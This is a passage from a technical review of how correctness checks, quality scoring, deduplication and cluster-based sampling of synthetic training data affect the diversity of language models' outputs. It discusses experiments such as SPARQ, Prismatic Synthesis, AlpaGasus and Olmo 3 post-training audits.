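They tested this explanation by changing the verifier. When they checked solutions against the known answers, pass@k did not fall for large k. The loss returned when the stronger 72-billion-parameter model checked the smaller model's solutions, because it still approved some wrong answers.

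The number of samples could explain why Song and colleagues' result with known answers seems to conflict with the tail narrowing that Ding and colleagues found, also with known answers. Song and colleagues' standard set-up drew 128 solutions per problem. With that many samples, a problem with a 5 per cent success rate would have no correct solution, and so drop out of the data, only 0.14 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for eight samples. The two groups also measured different things. A data set can shift towards easy problems while the model trained on it can still solve hard ones occasionally.

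Pass@k does not measure variety among correct solutions either. A model that always used the same correct method for each problem would score 100 per cent. The experiment with known answers therefore shows that the model could still reach correct answers, but not whether it lost alternative methods.

Requiring a solution to pass several different checks may reduce the number of wrong solutions that are accepted. For Qwen-2-72B, three ways of prompting the model to check its answers each raised the accuracy of the kept solutions by 2.1 to 2.5 percentage points. Keeping only solutions that passed all three raised it by 3.7 points. Song and colleagues tested this combination in a single round, so its effect on diversity over repeated training is unknown. A stricter combination could also reject more of the rare correct answers.

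### Filtering for difficulty and variety

The experiments above started with fixed sets of problems. *SPARQ* (2025) has a language model write new problems as well, so the filter is used to select which problems to keep. Its title refers to quality-diversity algorithms, which search for good examples of many different kinds instead of a single best one.

The researchers used Gemma-2-27b-it to write problems and intended solutions, starting from the 7,500 training problems in MATH. A smaller student model, Gemma-2-9b, then attempted each new problem 16 times. The solve-rate is the share of attempts that reached the intended answer, and the quality score is

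quality = 1 − solve-rate, if the solve-rate is between 0.1 and 0.9; otherwise 0

Quality here means how difficult a problem is for the student. The filter discards problems with a score of 0, so with 16 attempts per problem, only those the student solves between 2 and 14 times remain. The training data consist of these problems and the student's own successful solutions.

This score favours hard problems over easy ones, which counteracts the usual bias of a correctness check. But it still removes the hardest problems. A student that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time has only about a 19 per cent chance of solving it at least twice in 16 attempts.

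The intended answer can also be wrong. One problem was to find a quadratic with −2i as a root and a constant term of 5. The intended solution adds 5 to x² + 4 to get x² + 9, whose constant term is 9. Two of the student's 16 attempts reached the same wrong answer, so the problem received a high quality score of 0.875. When the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash solve a sample of the problems independently, its answers disagreed with the intended ones more often for problems with low solve rates.

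A language model labelled each problem with up to three skills, such as algebra or polynomial factoring. The diversity of a set of problems is the number of different skills in it. The generation experiments limited the labels to the 100 most common skills in the original data.

The main test of filtering began with 300,000 generated problems. After removing those with a quality score of 0, the researchers had about 150,000 left and kept one correct solution for each. They then selected training sets of equal size, from 4,096 to 32,768 examples, in four ways:

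- at random
- for quality, by drawing problems with scores around a chosen average, up to 0.8
- for diversity, by choosing combinations of skills that together included as many different skills as possible, then sampling evenly from those combinations
- for both, by choosing diverse combinations of skills and then taking high-quality problems from each

The researchers tested in-distribution performance on the MATH test set and out-of-distribution performance on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. They counted an AIME problem as solved if any of up to 96 attempts was correct.

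Filtering for both criteria gave the best results on both tests at nearly every training-set size. It beat random selection on MATH by up to 3 percentage points. A model trained on about 32,000 examples filtered this way scored 45.5 per cent, close to the 47 per cent that the paper's best model scored with 500,000.

Filtering for quality alone improved MATH accuracy more than filtering for diversity alone. With the largest training sets, raising the average quality score from 0.2 to 0.8 improved MATH accuracy by more than 2.5 points, even though the harder problems probably included more errors. Filtering for diversity alone was no better than random selection on MATH, but it raised the AIME score with 96 attempts from 19 to 25 per cent, about as much as filtering for both did.

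The benefit of diversity on AIME became clear only with 16 or more attempts per problem. A model that has learned a wider range of techniques may solve more problems when it can try many times, even if its first attempt is no better. A developer who measured only single-answer accuracy would miss this advantage.

These results agree with Havrilla and colleagues' conclusion about quality and diversity. But AIME differs from MATH mostly in difficulty, so it is a limited test of generalisation to new kinds of problem. Each AIME paper has just 15 questions, so a difference of 6 points represents only a few problems unless the test combined papers from many years.

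The diversity filter may have changed something that the count of skills does not measure. If the filter was also limited to 100 common skills, a random set of several thousand problems would probably contain nearly all of them. The improvement would then have come from spreading the examples more evenly across combinations of skills.

The number of solutions per problem also mattered less than the worked example might suggest. In a separate experiment, the researchers first kept all successful solutions, which gave easy problems more weight, and then removed three-quarters of the solutions to problems with a solve rate of at least 0.5. This corrected the balance without adding any solutions to hard problems. With 100,000 generated problems, the change raised accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. With 300,000, it cut the training set from 500,000 examples to 350,000 and lowered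 accuracy.

Trying to generate more varied problems worked less well than filtering for variety. One method repeatedly chose high-quality problems from different skill combinations as examples for generating new ones. After filtering, its data contained about 3,000 combinations, compared with 2,000 from a simpler method that always drew on the original problems at random. But the student model scored 44 per cent on MATH with the more varied data and 47 per cent with the simpler method's data, which also led to better results on AIME.

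The researchers give two possible reasons. First, the simpler method yielded more usable problems from the same number of attempts, so its training set was larger. Second, the more complex method reused difficult problems, including some that only looked difficult because their intended answers were wrong, and reusing those tended to produce more faulty problems. Filtering a finished collection once avoids this feedback.

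### Measuring diversity by its effect on the model

Skill labels depend on a language model's classification of each problem. *Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead measured diversity by how the examples would change a model during training. For each example, the loss measures how poorly the model predicts the solution. The gradient is a vector that shows how a small change in each model parameter would affect the loss. Two examples with similar gradients would change the model in similar ways, even if their wording differs.

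Their measure, G-Vendi, is based on the entropy of these gradients and applies the idea of the Vendi score to them instead of to text embeddings. For two examples with gradients of length 1, the Vendi formula gives an effective number of about 1.22 examples if the cosine between the gradients is 0.9, and about 1.99 if it is 0.1. Two geometry problems that differ only in names and numbers could therefore count as nearly one example, while two similarly worded problems that require different steps could count as almost two.

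Jung and colleagues tested G-Vendi in more than 300 training runs, controlling for the amount and quality of the data. The tasks were mathematical reasoning and natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. On both tasks, ranking the training sets by G-Vendi gave almost the same order as ranking them by the resulting models' average accuracy on out-of-distribution tests, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. Measures based on word sequences or embeddings predicted this accuracy less well.

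This correlation is stronger evidence for the value of diversity than a comparison of two filters, because it covers many training sets and two tasks. It also suggests that earlier experiments could disagree partly because they measured diversity differently. But it doesn't show how much diversity an ordinary correctness filter removes, and it may be weaker when a developer compares similar data sets than when the data sets vary widely. The gradients also come from a particular model, so a different model could give a different ranking.

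Jung and colleagues then developed Prismatic Synthesis, a method that finds regions of gradient space with few examples and generates new data to fill them. Performance on in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests kept improving as they added more of this data.

The researchers used the method to train PrismMath-7B on data from a 32-billion-parameter model, without human checking. It beat R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose training data came from the 671-billion-parameter R1 model, on six of seven difficult mathematics tests. The result shows that a smaller generator can produce competitive training data, but it doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, because the two data sets came from different generators and may also have differed in other ways.

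Diverse generation worked better with Prismatic Synthesis than in *SPARQ*. This may be because examples with unusual gradients are more likely than new skill combinations to teach a model something new. Testing this would require running both methods with the same generator, error check and number of training examples.

### Rejecting part of an answer

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies verifiers that check after each token whether the text so far can still lead to a valid answer. This can save a lot of computation, because the generator can stop working on answers that have already failed.

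Rejecting individual tokens can change the mix of valid answers even if the verifier never makes a mistake. Suppose a generator writes three binary digits at random, and an answer is valid if it contains at least one zero. If the verifier rejects only complete answers, each of the seven valid strings appears one seventh of the time. If it checks each token instead, it forces the last digit to be 0 whenever the first two are 11. The string 110 then appears a quarter of the time and each of the other six an eighth of the time, so the effective number of answers falls from 7 to about 6.7.

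Botta and colleagues tested a version with backtracking. When the verifier rejects the text so far, the algorithm erases the last few tokens, replaces them with the most probable ones and continues sampling. The replacement step favours typical text, so it could reduce diversity.

In their first experiment, a small model completed strings of 32 round and square brackets, in which every bracket had to close correctly. Backtracking up to four times, by four tokens each time, reduced errors in 10,000 completions from 462 to 200. The researchers then sampled ten completions for each of 100 prompts. On average, 5.52 of the ten were distinct with backtracking, compared with 5.84 with ordinary sampling.

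The paper reports standard errors of 3.28 and 3.29, but these must be standard deviations, because averages over 100 prompts could not be so uncertain when every value lies between 1 and 10. If so, and if the two sets of results are treated as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 1.2 distinct completions to a gain of 0.6. The experiment therefore found no clear loss, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

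Some of the spread comes from the prompts, which already contained 25 to 31 of the 32 brackets, so some had only one valid completion while others had many. The count also appears to include incorrect completions. At the error rates above, ordinary sampling would produce about 0.26 more errors per ten completions, which could account for most of its small advantage in diversity.

In a second experiment, CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote test cases for a simple Python function that adds an item to a list. The researchers requested 800 test cases in each run and counted those that were both correct and different from the others for the same prompt. The table compares backtracking with ordinary sampling and with block best-of-n, which generates n candidates for each section of an answer and keeps the one the verifier scores highest.

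| Method | Distinct correct test cases, as a share of those requested | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 66.0% | 38,231 |
| Backtracking | 71.4% | 39,443 |
| Block best-of-2 | 68.4% | 39,364 |
| Block best-of-4 | 62.3% | 65,496 |
| Block best-of-8 | 55.9% | 122,933 |

Backtracking scored 5.4 points higher than ordinary sampling on distinct correct test cases, a difference only a little larger than ordinary sampling's standard error of 4.2 points. Block best-of-n got worse as the number of candidates increased, despite generating far more text. Picking the highest score from more candidates may have led to repeated test cases, but the measure combines variety and correctness, so more errors could also have contributed.

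The results suggest that rejecting only text that is likely to fail can preserve more variety than always choosing the highest-scoring text. But they come from one toy language and one simple programming task, and Botta and colleagues did not train a model on the outputs. A useful test for training data would compare backtracking with rejecting complete answers, using the same amount of compute for each, then measure how many hard problems remain and how accurately the trained models solve new kinds of problem.

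## Audits of released data sets and models: what was removed and where diversity fell

The experiments described so far changed one part of a pipeline and kept the rest as constant as possible. Developers' pipelines combine several generators, filters and training stages, and a full rerun without the filter is expensive. If developers publish counts from before and after filtering, those counts can show which kinds of text a filter removed. Copies of a model saved after each training stage can show when its output became less varied. Establishing the cause of either change would require altering the data and training the model again.

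### What judges removed

AlpaGasus, a filtered version of the Alpaca instruction set, is an early example. Alpaca has 52,002 examples, and its answers came from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. They then fine-tuned Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, these models did better on four sets of test instructions than models fine-tuned on all of Alpaca.

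The filter removed a larger share of programming examples than of other examples. Chen and colleagues searched for the names of programming languages and counted 718 coding examples before filtering and 85 afterwards, a loss of 88 per cent compared with 82 per cent overall. A random filter of the same strictness would have kept about 127, with a standard deviation of about 10, so chance doesn't explain the shortfall. Coding examples fell from 1.4 to 0.9 per cent of the data.

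Filtering's effect on coding is less clear. One test set sorts its instructions into 29 skills. The filtered 7-billion-parameter model did at least as well as the Alpaca model on 22 of them, but code generation was among the seven where it had no advantage. Chen and colleagues attribute this weakness to the loss of coding examples and recommend keeping the data balanced across categories. On HumanEval, which runs the programs a model writes, the filtered model scored 12.2 per cent and the Alpaca model 11.7 per cent. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the difference is less than one problem, which is too small to show harm or benefit.

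The counts also don't show that the filter was wrong about the coding examples. If text-davinci-003 wrote worse code than prose, an accurate judge would discard more code. Running the discarded programs would help settle this.

Results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, show why an audit needs a random control to separate the effect of the filter from the effect of using less data. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 40.9 per cent after training on all of Alpaca, 38.8 per cent after training on the filtered data, and 36.9 per cent after training on about 9,000 randomly selected examples. The filter therefore chose better examples than random selection did, and the drop from the full-Alpaca score probably came from using less data. The 13-billion-parameter models ranked in the same order.

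The cut-off mattered a great deal because ChatGPT rated examples in half-point steps. Lowering it from 4.5 to 4.0 would have kept about 39,000 examples instead of 9,229, so more than half of Alpaca must have scored exactly 4.0. With so many examples just one step below the cut-off, even a slight bias in the ratings toward a familiar style could have determined which ones the filter kept.

*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a pipeline that discarded a much smaller share. It produces training data for agents that delegate parts of a task to other agents and decide which files and tools each of them may use. The language model GLM-5.2 generated 4,413 trajectories, which are step-by-step records of attempts at a task. The same model then judged the trajectories and kept the 2,871 that passed every criterion.

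The table compares the selection ratios, including those for two more data sets that Chen and colleagues filtered with ChatGPT. One contains GPT-4's answers to the Alpaca instructions, and the other is Dolly, a collection of prompts and answers written by people.

| Data | Filter | Candidates | Kept | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, original answers | ChatGPT score of at least 4.5 | 52,002 | 9,229 | 18% |
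| Alpaca, GPT-4's answers | ChatGPT score of at least 4.5 | about 52,000 | 13,721 | 26% |
| Dolly | ChatGPT score of at least 4.5 | about 15,000 | 2,996 | 20% |
| Agent trajectories (2026) | GLM-5.2, all criteria | 4,413 | 2,871 | 65% |

ChatGPT passed a larger share of GPT-4's answers than of the human ones. Typicality bias could explain this, but so could a real difference in accuracy or the different prompts in Dolly.

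For the agent data, the most common reason for rejection was a wrong or incomplete result (895 cases). The judge also found that 431 trajectories had not really used the skill the task was meant to exercise, 385 seemed unnatural, and 129 broke the rules on protected files. Some trajectories had more than one of these problems.

*From Procedures to Permissions* reports that filtering did not concentrate the data in one application area. The retained examples include software engineering, data analytics, security and compliance, business operations, and documentation, with the first three making up most of the set. This breakdown covers only the data after filtering, so on its own it can't show whether the filter changed the mix. A domain that fell from 20 to 5 per cent of the data would still appear in the list.

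The requirement that a trajectory seem natural is the most likely to reduce variety within a domain, since a judge could reject an unusual but valid approach as unnatural. It affected at most 9 per cent of the candidates. On a random sample of 100 trajectories, GPT-6 Sol agreed with 91 per cent of the original judge's decisions. Two judges that each kept 65 per cent at random would agree only about 55 per cent of the time, so the decisions were fairly consistent, but both judges could still share a bias towards typical behaviour.

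### Filtering whole prompts

Filtering out prompts directly affects diversity across prompts. In *R.I.P*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) started with more than 250,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They first removed non-English prompts and about 70,000 formulaic requests for image descriptions, which left 190,000.

In the main experiments, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 64 answers to each prompt and a reward model scored them. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair, with one answer to encourage and one to discourage. The filter, called Rejecting Instruction Preferences or RIP, then dropped a prompt if any of the following applied:

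- the lowest-scoring answer had too low a reward
- the lowest-scoring answer was too short
- the gap between the two rewards was too large

Yu and colleagues reasoned that an unclear prompt leads to poor and inconsistent answers. They tried cut-offs such as the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each measure and chose among them by experiment.

Training on prompts filtered with RIP, rather than on unfiltered prompts, raised the 8-billion-parameter model's scores on three tests of chat ability by about 9 to 10 points. The researchers mapped the prompts by similarity and found that filtering had removed some clusters they considered undesirable. According to an analysis with GPT-4, the filter removed noisy, ambiguous and unsafe prompts, as well as pairs in which the preference was wrong.

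The rules could also remove useful prompts. A request for the capital of a country has a short correct answer, so it may fail the length rule. A hard mathematics problem that the model solves in only a few of 64 attempts will have both good and bad answers, so its reward gap may be large enough for the prompt to be removed. An open-ended request to write something strange may be removed for the same reason. Counting how many such prompts RIP dropped would require labeling the whole collection before and after filtering.

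The low-reward rule also has the same weakness as pooled selection, because it compares rewards across prompts. The gap rule uses only reward differences between responses to the same prompt.

A second method, Self-RIP, applies the filter twice. The model is given eight retained prompts at a time and writes similar ones, which RIP then filters with the same cut-offs. A subject that the first filter removed can return only if the model introduces it without an example. Self-RIP scored higher than RIP on AlpacaEval 2 (60.2 against 57.8) but lower on WildBench (42.5 against 45.6). A narrower range of prompts might explain the lower score, but so might the fact that a model wrote them, whereas people wrote the WildChat prompts used for RIP.

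### Comparing finished data sets

Havrilla and colleagues proposed judging pipelines by the quality, diversity and complexity of the data they produce, where complexity means how difficult the examples are or how many parts they combine. In the methods they reviewed, quality often came from sampling a large, capable model, and diversity from starting with a large set of seed examples. The methods often did not explicitly account for complexity.

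These patterns make it hard to learn about filters by comparing instruction-tuned models. Havrilla and colleagues note that pipelines differ in their seed data, generators, prompts and filters, and that direct comparisons are scarce. If a model trained on AlpaGasus writes less varied answers than one trained on GPT-4's answers to the same instructions, the cause could be the filter, the different generator or the smaller number of examples. Controlled comparisons of filters at equal data set size avoid this problem. An audit can approximate such a comparison if developers release the discarded candidates along with the retained ones.

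### Diversity after each training stage

After pre-training, developers usually train the base model in up to three further stages. Supervised fine-tuning uses example answers, in many pipelines selected by a filter. Preference optimisation uses pairs of a better and a worse answer. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one without a separate reward model. The final stage is often reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers it generates during training.

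Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared these stages in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, using saved versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the mean pairwise distance between the answers' embeddings. The table gives the remaining diversity as a percentage of the base model's.

| Version of Olmo 3 | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
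|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

The Think version lost 62 per cent of the base model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million worked solutions from two models. That figure is the size of the finished set, so it doesn't show what share of the solutions was kept. The Instruct version went through the same three stages, but its 2.2 million fine-tuning examples came from a wider range of sources, and it lost much more diversity in DPO. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and lost little diversity, but its answers were much less accurate than those of the other two.

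Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the stage at which diversity falls depends on the data as well as the training method. They recommend taking fine-tuning data from more than one or two models when diversity matters. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of source models, because Instruct was fine-tuned from the already fine-tuned Think model, on data that covered other tasks and left out the written reasoning. The researchers also sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0.

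*The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports different results for an older model family. It compares three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model: the base model Mistral, a fine-tuned version of it, and Zephyr, which adds DPO. The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions and grouped those that shared many words. The average number of groups per question was 9.28 for the base model, 8.63 after fine-tuning and 8.01 after DPO.

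By this measure, fine-tuning and DPO contributed almost equally to homogenisation, but *The Alignment Tax* names DPO as the main cause. It bases this claim on the share of questions for which all ten answers fell into one group. That share rose from zero to 1.5 per cent (three of 200 questions) with fine-tuning and to 4 per cent (eight questions) with DPO. Grouping by shared words can also miss answers that say the same thing differently.

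In Olmo 3, fine-tuning caused the biggest loss of diversity in one version, and DPO caused a large further loss in the other. Neither study supports a general rule that one stage is responsible, so an audit of filtering has to cover both the fine-tuning examples and the preference pairs.

### Fine-tuning and the diversity of its data

These differences make more sense if fine-tuning moves a model towards the diversity of its training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* presents evidence for this using the collision ratio, which is the probability that two answers from the model match, divided by the probability that two answers from the target population match. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as the population. For programs, the measure uses degrees of structural similarity instead of exact matches.

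The researchers fine-tuned four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on human solutions to programming problems. Before fine-tuning, the ratios comparing the models' variety with that of human programmers ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than the programmers and others less. Fine-tuning moved both high and low ratios towards 1. On three public opinion surveys, three of the four models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and all four ended close to 1.

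They also prove that a model can't match its target closely and still differ greatly from it in diversity:

|C(target) − C(model)| ≤ √KL

Here C is the probability that two answers match, and KL is the divergence of the target from the model. The guarantee is loose unless the divergence is very small. If the target has 20 equally common answers, its C is 0.05. With a divergence of 0.01, the model's C could be as high as 0.15, leaving it with fewer than seven effective choices.

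In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning reduced diversity. They asked models for stories and had a judge label features such as the setting, genre and main character's name. The entropy of these labels fell as the number of fine-tuning examples grew, and models that fitted the fine-tuning data better wrote less varied stories. Diversity increased with model size among base models but decreased with size among instruction-tuned models.

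The two results are compatible because the data differed. Springer and colleagues argue that instruction data contains a narrower range of meanings than the text used to train the base model, so a model that fits it well also becomes narrow. In Olmo 3, however, fine-tuning on the broader Instruct data raised diversity from 38 to 62 per cent of the base model's level.

This implies that more training on a narrow filtered set would make the model's output more like that set rather than restore what the filter removed. This is an inference, because none of these three studies compared filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data.

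### Fewer errors, less varied form or less varied content

A drop in diversity is harmless if the missing outputs were wrong. To estimate how much of the loss in Olmo 3 was harmless, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among all answers and then among correct answers alone. On the instruction test IFEval, 83 per cent of the loss remained among correct answers, so most of it was a real loss of diversity. The share remaining was 57 to 64 per cent in mathematics. It was 38 per cent on one programming test and below 10 per cent on another, so much of the apparent loss in code came from removing errors.

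Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, studied the same problem with 108 open-ended programming tasks. The instructions described the input but not what the program should do with it. The researchers counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input, and treated two valid programs as equivalent in meaning if they returned the same results. Effective semantic diversity is then

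(number of different valid programs) / (number of programs generated)

Preference-tuned models wrote programs with less varied wording and structure than fine-tuned models did, but had higher effective semantic diversity. In an earlier workshop version, Shypula and colleagues summarised this as a loss of variety in form but not in content.

The later version qualifies this result. Among valid programs alone, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates in meaning than fine-tuned models did. They scored higher because they wrote many more valid programs. Suppose each model writes 32 programs. The fine-tuned model produces 16 valid programs, of which 12 are different, and the preference-tuned model produces 28, of which 16 are different. Effective diversity rises from 0.38 to 0.50, but the share of valid programs that repeat another rises from 25 to 43 per cent.

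A developer who uses a verifier would get more distinct programs from the preference-tuned model than from the fine-tuned one for the same number of samples. But if the developer needs a fixed number of valid examples and doesn't remove duplicates, the fine-tuned model would give a more varied set.

The effect on form and content also reverses in creative writing. Shypula and colleagues found that preference tuning made the wording of stories more varied, while a judge found their ideas more alike. In Olmo 3's Think version, a length-adjusted distinct-n score for stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The claim that preference tuning reduces variety of form more than content holds for the programs as a whole but should not be extended to prose.

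### Tracing a recurring story

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, looked for the origin of one loss of variety, the reuse of the same few words in stories written by language models. They gave four models from different developers five simple prompts such as "Write a story" and collected 20,000 stories. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3 per cent of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51 per cent and "Elias" in 27 per cent, and the other words included "clockmaker" and "librarian".

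One of the four models was a version of Olmo 3, whose training data is public. The words were rare in its initial training data. In the data for the later stages, Hamilton and Mimno identified 78,958 stories, of which 3,053 contained at least one of the 11 words. They also broke the count down by stage, including only the preferred answer from each preference pair. (The stage counts add up to 3,010, slightly below the reported total.)

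| Stage | Stories | Containing any of the 11 words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

An ordinary word such as "baker" or "mayor" was enough for inclusion, so the 3,053 stories are not all about lighthouses. Even so, they make up less than 4 per cent of the stories in the later stages. The name "Elias" appeared about 3 times per million words in a collection of recent novels, 53 times in these training stories and 2,428 times in the stories the four models generated. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that frequency in the training data can't explain the pattern's dominance.

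They speculate that training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, and so to favour the safest remaining examples. Selection could explain the higher shares in the DPO and reinforcement-learning data, but the stages also drew on different collections of prompts. Comparing the preferred and rejected stories within each pair would be more informative. If the words were equally common in both, a preference for these stories would be a less likely explanation.

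*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) calls this work "an end-to-end attribution" of the pattern to its source documents. That overstates the evidence, because Hamilton and Mimno locate the words in the data but don't test their effect. A direct test would be to train one copy of Olmo 3 without the 3,053 stories and another without 3,053 randomly chosen ones. If both copies still wrote about Elias and his lighthouse, the cause would have to lie elsewhere in the data or in the training method.

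## Deduplication and cluster-based sampling: how they work and what trials found

Scorers that rate each text on its own miss repetition. Deduplication compares texts with each other and removes repeats, while cluster-based sampling sorts texts into groups and reserves places for each group. Both depend on what counts as a repeat, and *DataComp-LM* (2024), a study of selecting web text for training, notes that "duplicate" has no clear definition. It can mean an exact copy, a document that differs only in its header or footer, or a mostly original document with some widely repeated boilerplate. In synthetic data, it can also mean the same content in different words.

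### Exact copies and word overlap

The deduplication method that needs the least computation uses a hash function, which turns a text into a short code. Identical texts get the same code, so a program can go through the data once and keep only the first text with each code. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the data, and there is no threshold to set, but the developer must choose which fields to compare. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for synthetic data, hashes the instruction and answer together for ordinary fine-tuning examples, so it keeps different answers to the same prompt. Hashing the instruction alone would leave only one answer per prompt.

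In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) also looked for exact matches between parts of documents. Their program sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, which puts repeated passages next to each other. It then removes any passage of at least 50 tokens that occurs in more than one document. The running time is again proportional to the size of the data. The method removed 7.18 per cent of the tokens in C4, a large collection of web pages.

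A language model that writes the same instruction twice usually changes a few words, so exact matching misses most repeats in synthetic data. An early remedy came from *Self-Instruct* (2022), which used GPT-3 to expand 175 human-written instructions into a set of 52,445. It measured overlap with ROUGE-L, which has this form when both texts count equally:

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

Here m and n are the lengths of the two texts in words, and L is the length of the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. The pipeline accepted a new instruction only if its score against every instruction already in the pool was below 0.7.

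Suppose the pool contains "Write a short poem about an optimistic goldfish". The instruction "Write a short story about an optimistic goldfish" shares seven of its eight words in order and scores 0.875, so the filter rejects it, although a story is a different task. "Compose some cheerful verse about a pet fish" scores 0.125, so the filter accepts it, although the task is nearly the same. The method also slows as the pool grows, because it compares each new instruction with all the earlier ones. A pool of 52,445 requires about 1.4 billion comparisons.

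### MinHash

MinHash finds texts with high word overlap without comparing every pair. It is based on the Jaccard similarity s, which is the number of distinct n-grams two texts share divided by the number of distinct n-grams that occur in either. Lee and colleagues used n-grams of five tokens.

The program applies a random hash function to every five-token run in a text and records only the smallest result. Each run in the two texts combined is equally likely to produce the smallest value, so the two texts get the same value with probability s. Lee and colleagues used 9,000 values per text, in 450 groups of 20. Two texts become possible duplicates if all 20 values agree in at least one group:

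P(possible duplicate) = 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

This probability rises from 1.6 per cent at a similarity of 0.6 to 30 per cent at 0.7 and 99.5 per cent at 0.8. A slower check then compares the possible duplicates directly, counting the tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other and dividing by the length of the longer text. If the result is below 0.2, the two texts count as duplicates.

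The procedure runs in linear time on ordinary processors. It flagged 3.04 per cent of the documents in C4 and 13.63 per cent in RealNews, a collection of news articles. Much of the repeated text in C4 was computer-generated, with only names, dates or products changed.

MinHash tolerates less rewording than one might expect from its thresholds. A text of 100 tokens has 96 five-token runs. Replacing one token in the middle changes five of them and lowers the similarity to 0.90. Replacing four tokens that are far apart changes 20 runs and lowers it to 0.66, where the two texts have about a 9 per cent chance of being flagged as possible duplicates. A paraphrase by a language model changes far more than four tokens.

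Developers still use the method because it is fast. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) runs exact hashing, then MinHash, then an edit-distance check. The developers accept some false matches so that they can repeat the process whenever they add data.

### Embedding similarity

Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, used embeddings to find items with the same content in a different form. Their algorithm has five steps:

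1. Compute an embedding for every item.
2. Sort the embeddings into k clusters with k-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair within each cluster.
4. Treat pairs with a similarity of at least 1 − ε as duplicates.
5. Keep the item in each group of duplicates that is least similar to the cluster's centre, and remove the others.

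The last step favours the least typical version of a repeated item, but it takes no account of quality.

Clustering saves time because the program never compares items in different clusters. With n items in k clusters of similar size, the number of comparisons falls from about n² to n²/k. For LAION-440M, which has 440 million captioned images, using 50,000 clusters reduced the comparisons from 1.9 × 10¹⁷ to less than 5 × 10¹². The method still needs a neural network to embed every item, and NVIDIA's documentation for its version lists graphics processors as a requirement. Most synthetic instruction sets are small enough not to need clusters. Comparing every pair in a set the size of Alpaca takes about 1.4 billion similarity calculations, which one graphics processor can handle.

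Abbas and colleagues removed 37 per cent of the images from LAION without reducing the trained model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Removing 50 per cent lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing images at random lowered accuracy much more. On six out-of-distribution tests, average accuracy rose when they removed 37 per cent and was unchanged when they removed 50 per cent.

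LAION was an unusually easy case, however, because it included about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag and 318,000 of an icon reading "Image not found". A generated data set may contain few such copies but many texts that make the same point with different examples. Abbas and colleagues classify that kind of overlap as redundancy rather than duplication, and compare it to photographs of two different golden retrievers in two different parks. Their algorithm removes such pairs only if ε is large, but then it also starts to remove items that a model could learn from.

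### Quotas for clusters

Cluster-based sampling uses the same embeddings and clusters but doesn't look for duplicates. The developer ranks the texts in each cluster by score and keeps the best ones up to a quota. One formula covers the common choices:

quota for cluster c = N × (size of c)^γ / (sum of size^γ over all clusters)

N is the total number of texts to keep. The quotas are proportional to cluster size when γ = 1 and equal when γ = 0. Setting γ to 0.5 is a compromise that makes them proportional to the square root of cluster size.

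Suppose a generator writes 1,000 candidates that fall into clusters of 800, 150 and 50, and the developer wants to keep 100. The table gives the results of the three rules. Average scores are in standard deviations above the mean of all candidates, assuming scores follow the same normal distribution in every cluster.

| Quotas | Texts kept | Selection ratios | Effective number of clusters | Average score |
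|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 80, 15, 5 | 10%, 10%, 10% | 1.85 | 1.76 |
| Square root of size | 59, 26, 15 | 7%, 17%, 30% | 2.58 | 1.68 |
| Equal | 34, 33, 33 | 4%, 22%, 66% | 3.00 | 1.34 |

Square-root quotas triple the number of texts from the smallest cluster and lower the average score by only 0.08 standard deviations. Equal quotas lower it by about 0.4, because they keep two thirds of the smallest cluster, or 33 texts, and at least eight of those must come from the cluster's lower-scoring half. Protecting rare kinds of text therefore lowers average quality, and the loss rises sharply as the quotas approach equality.

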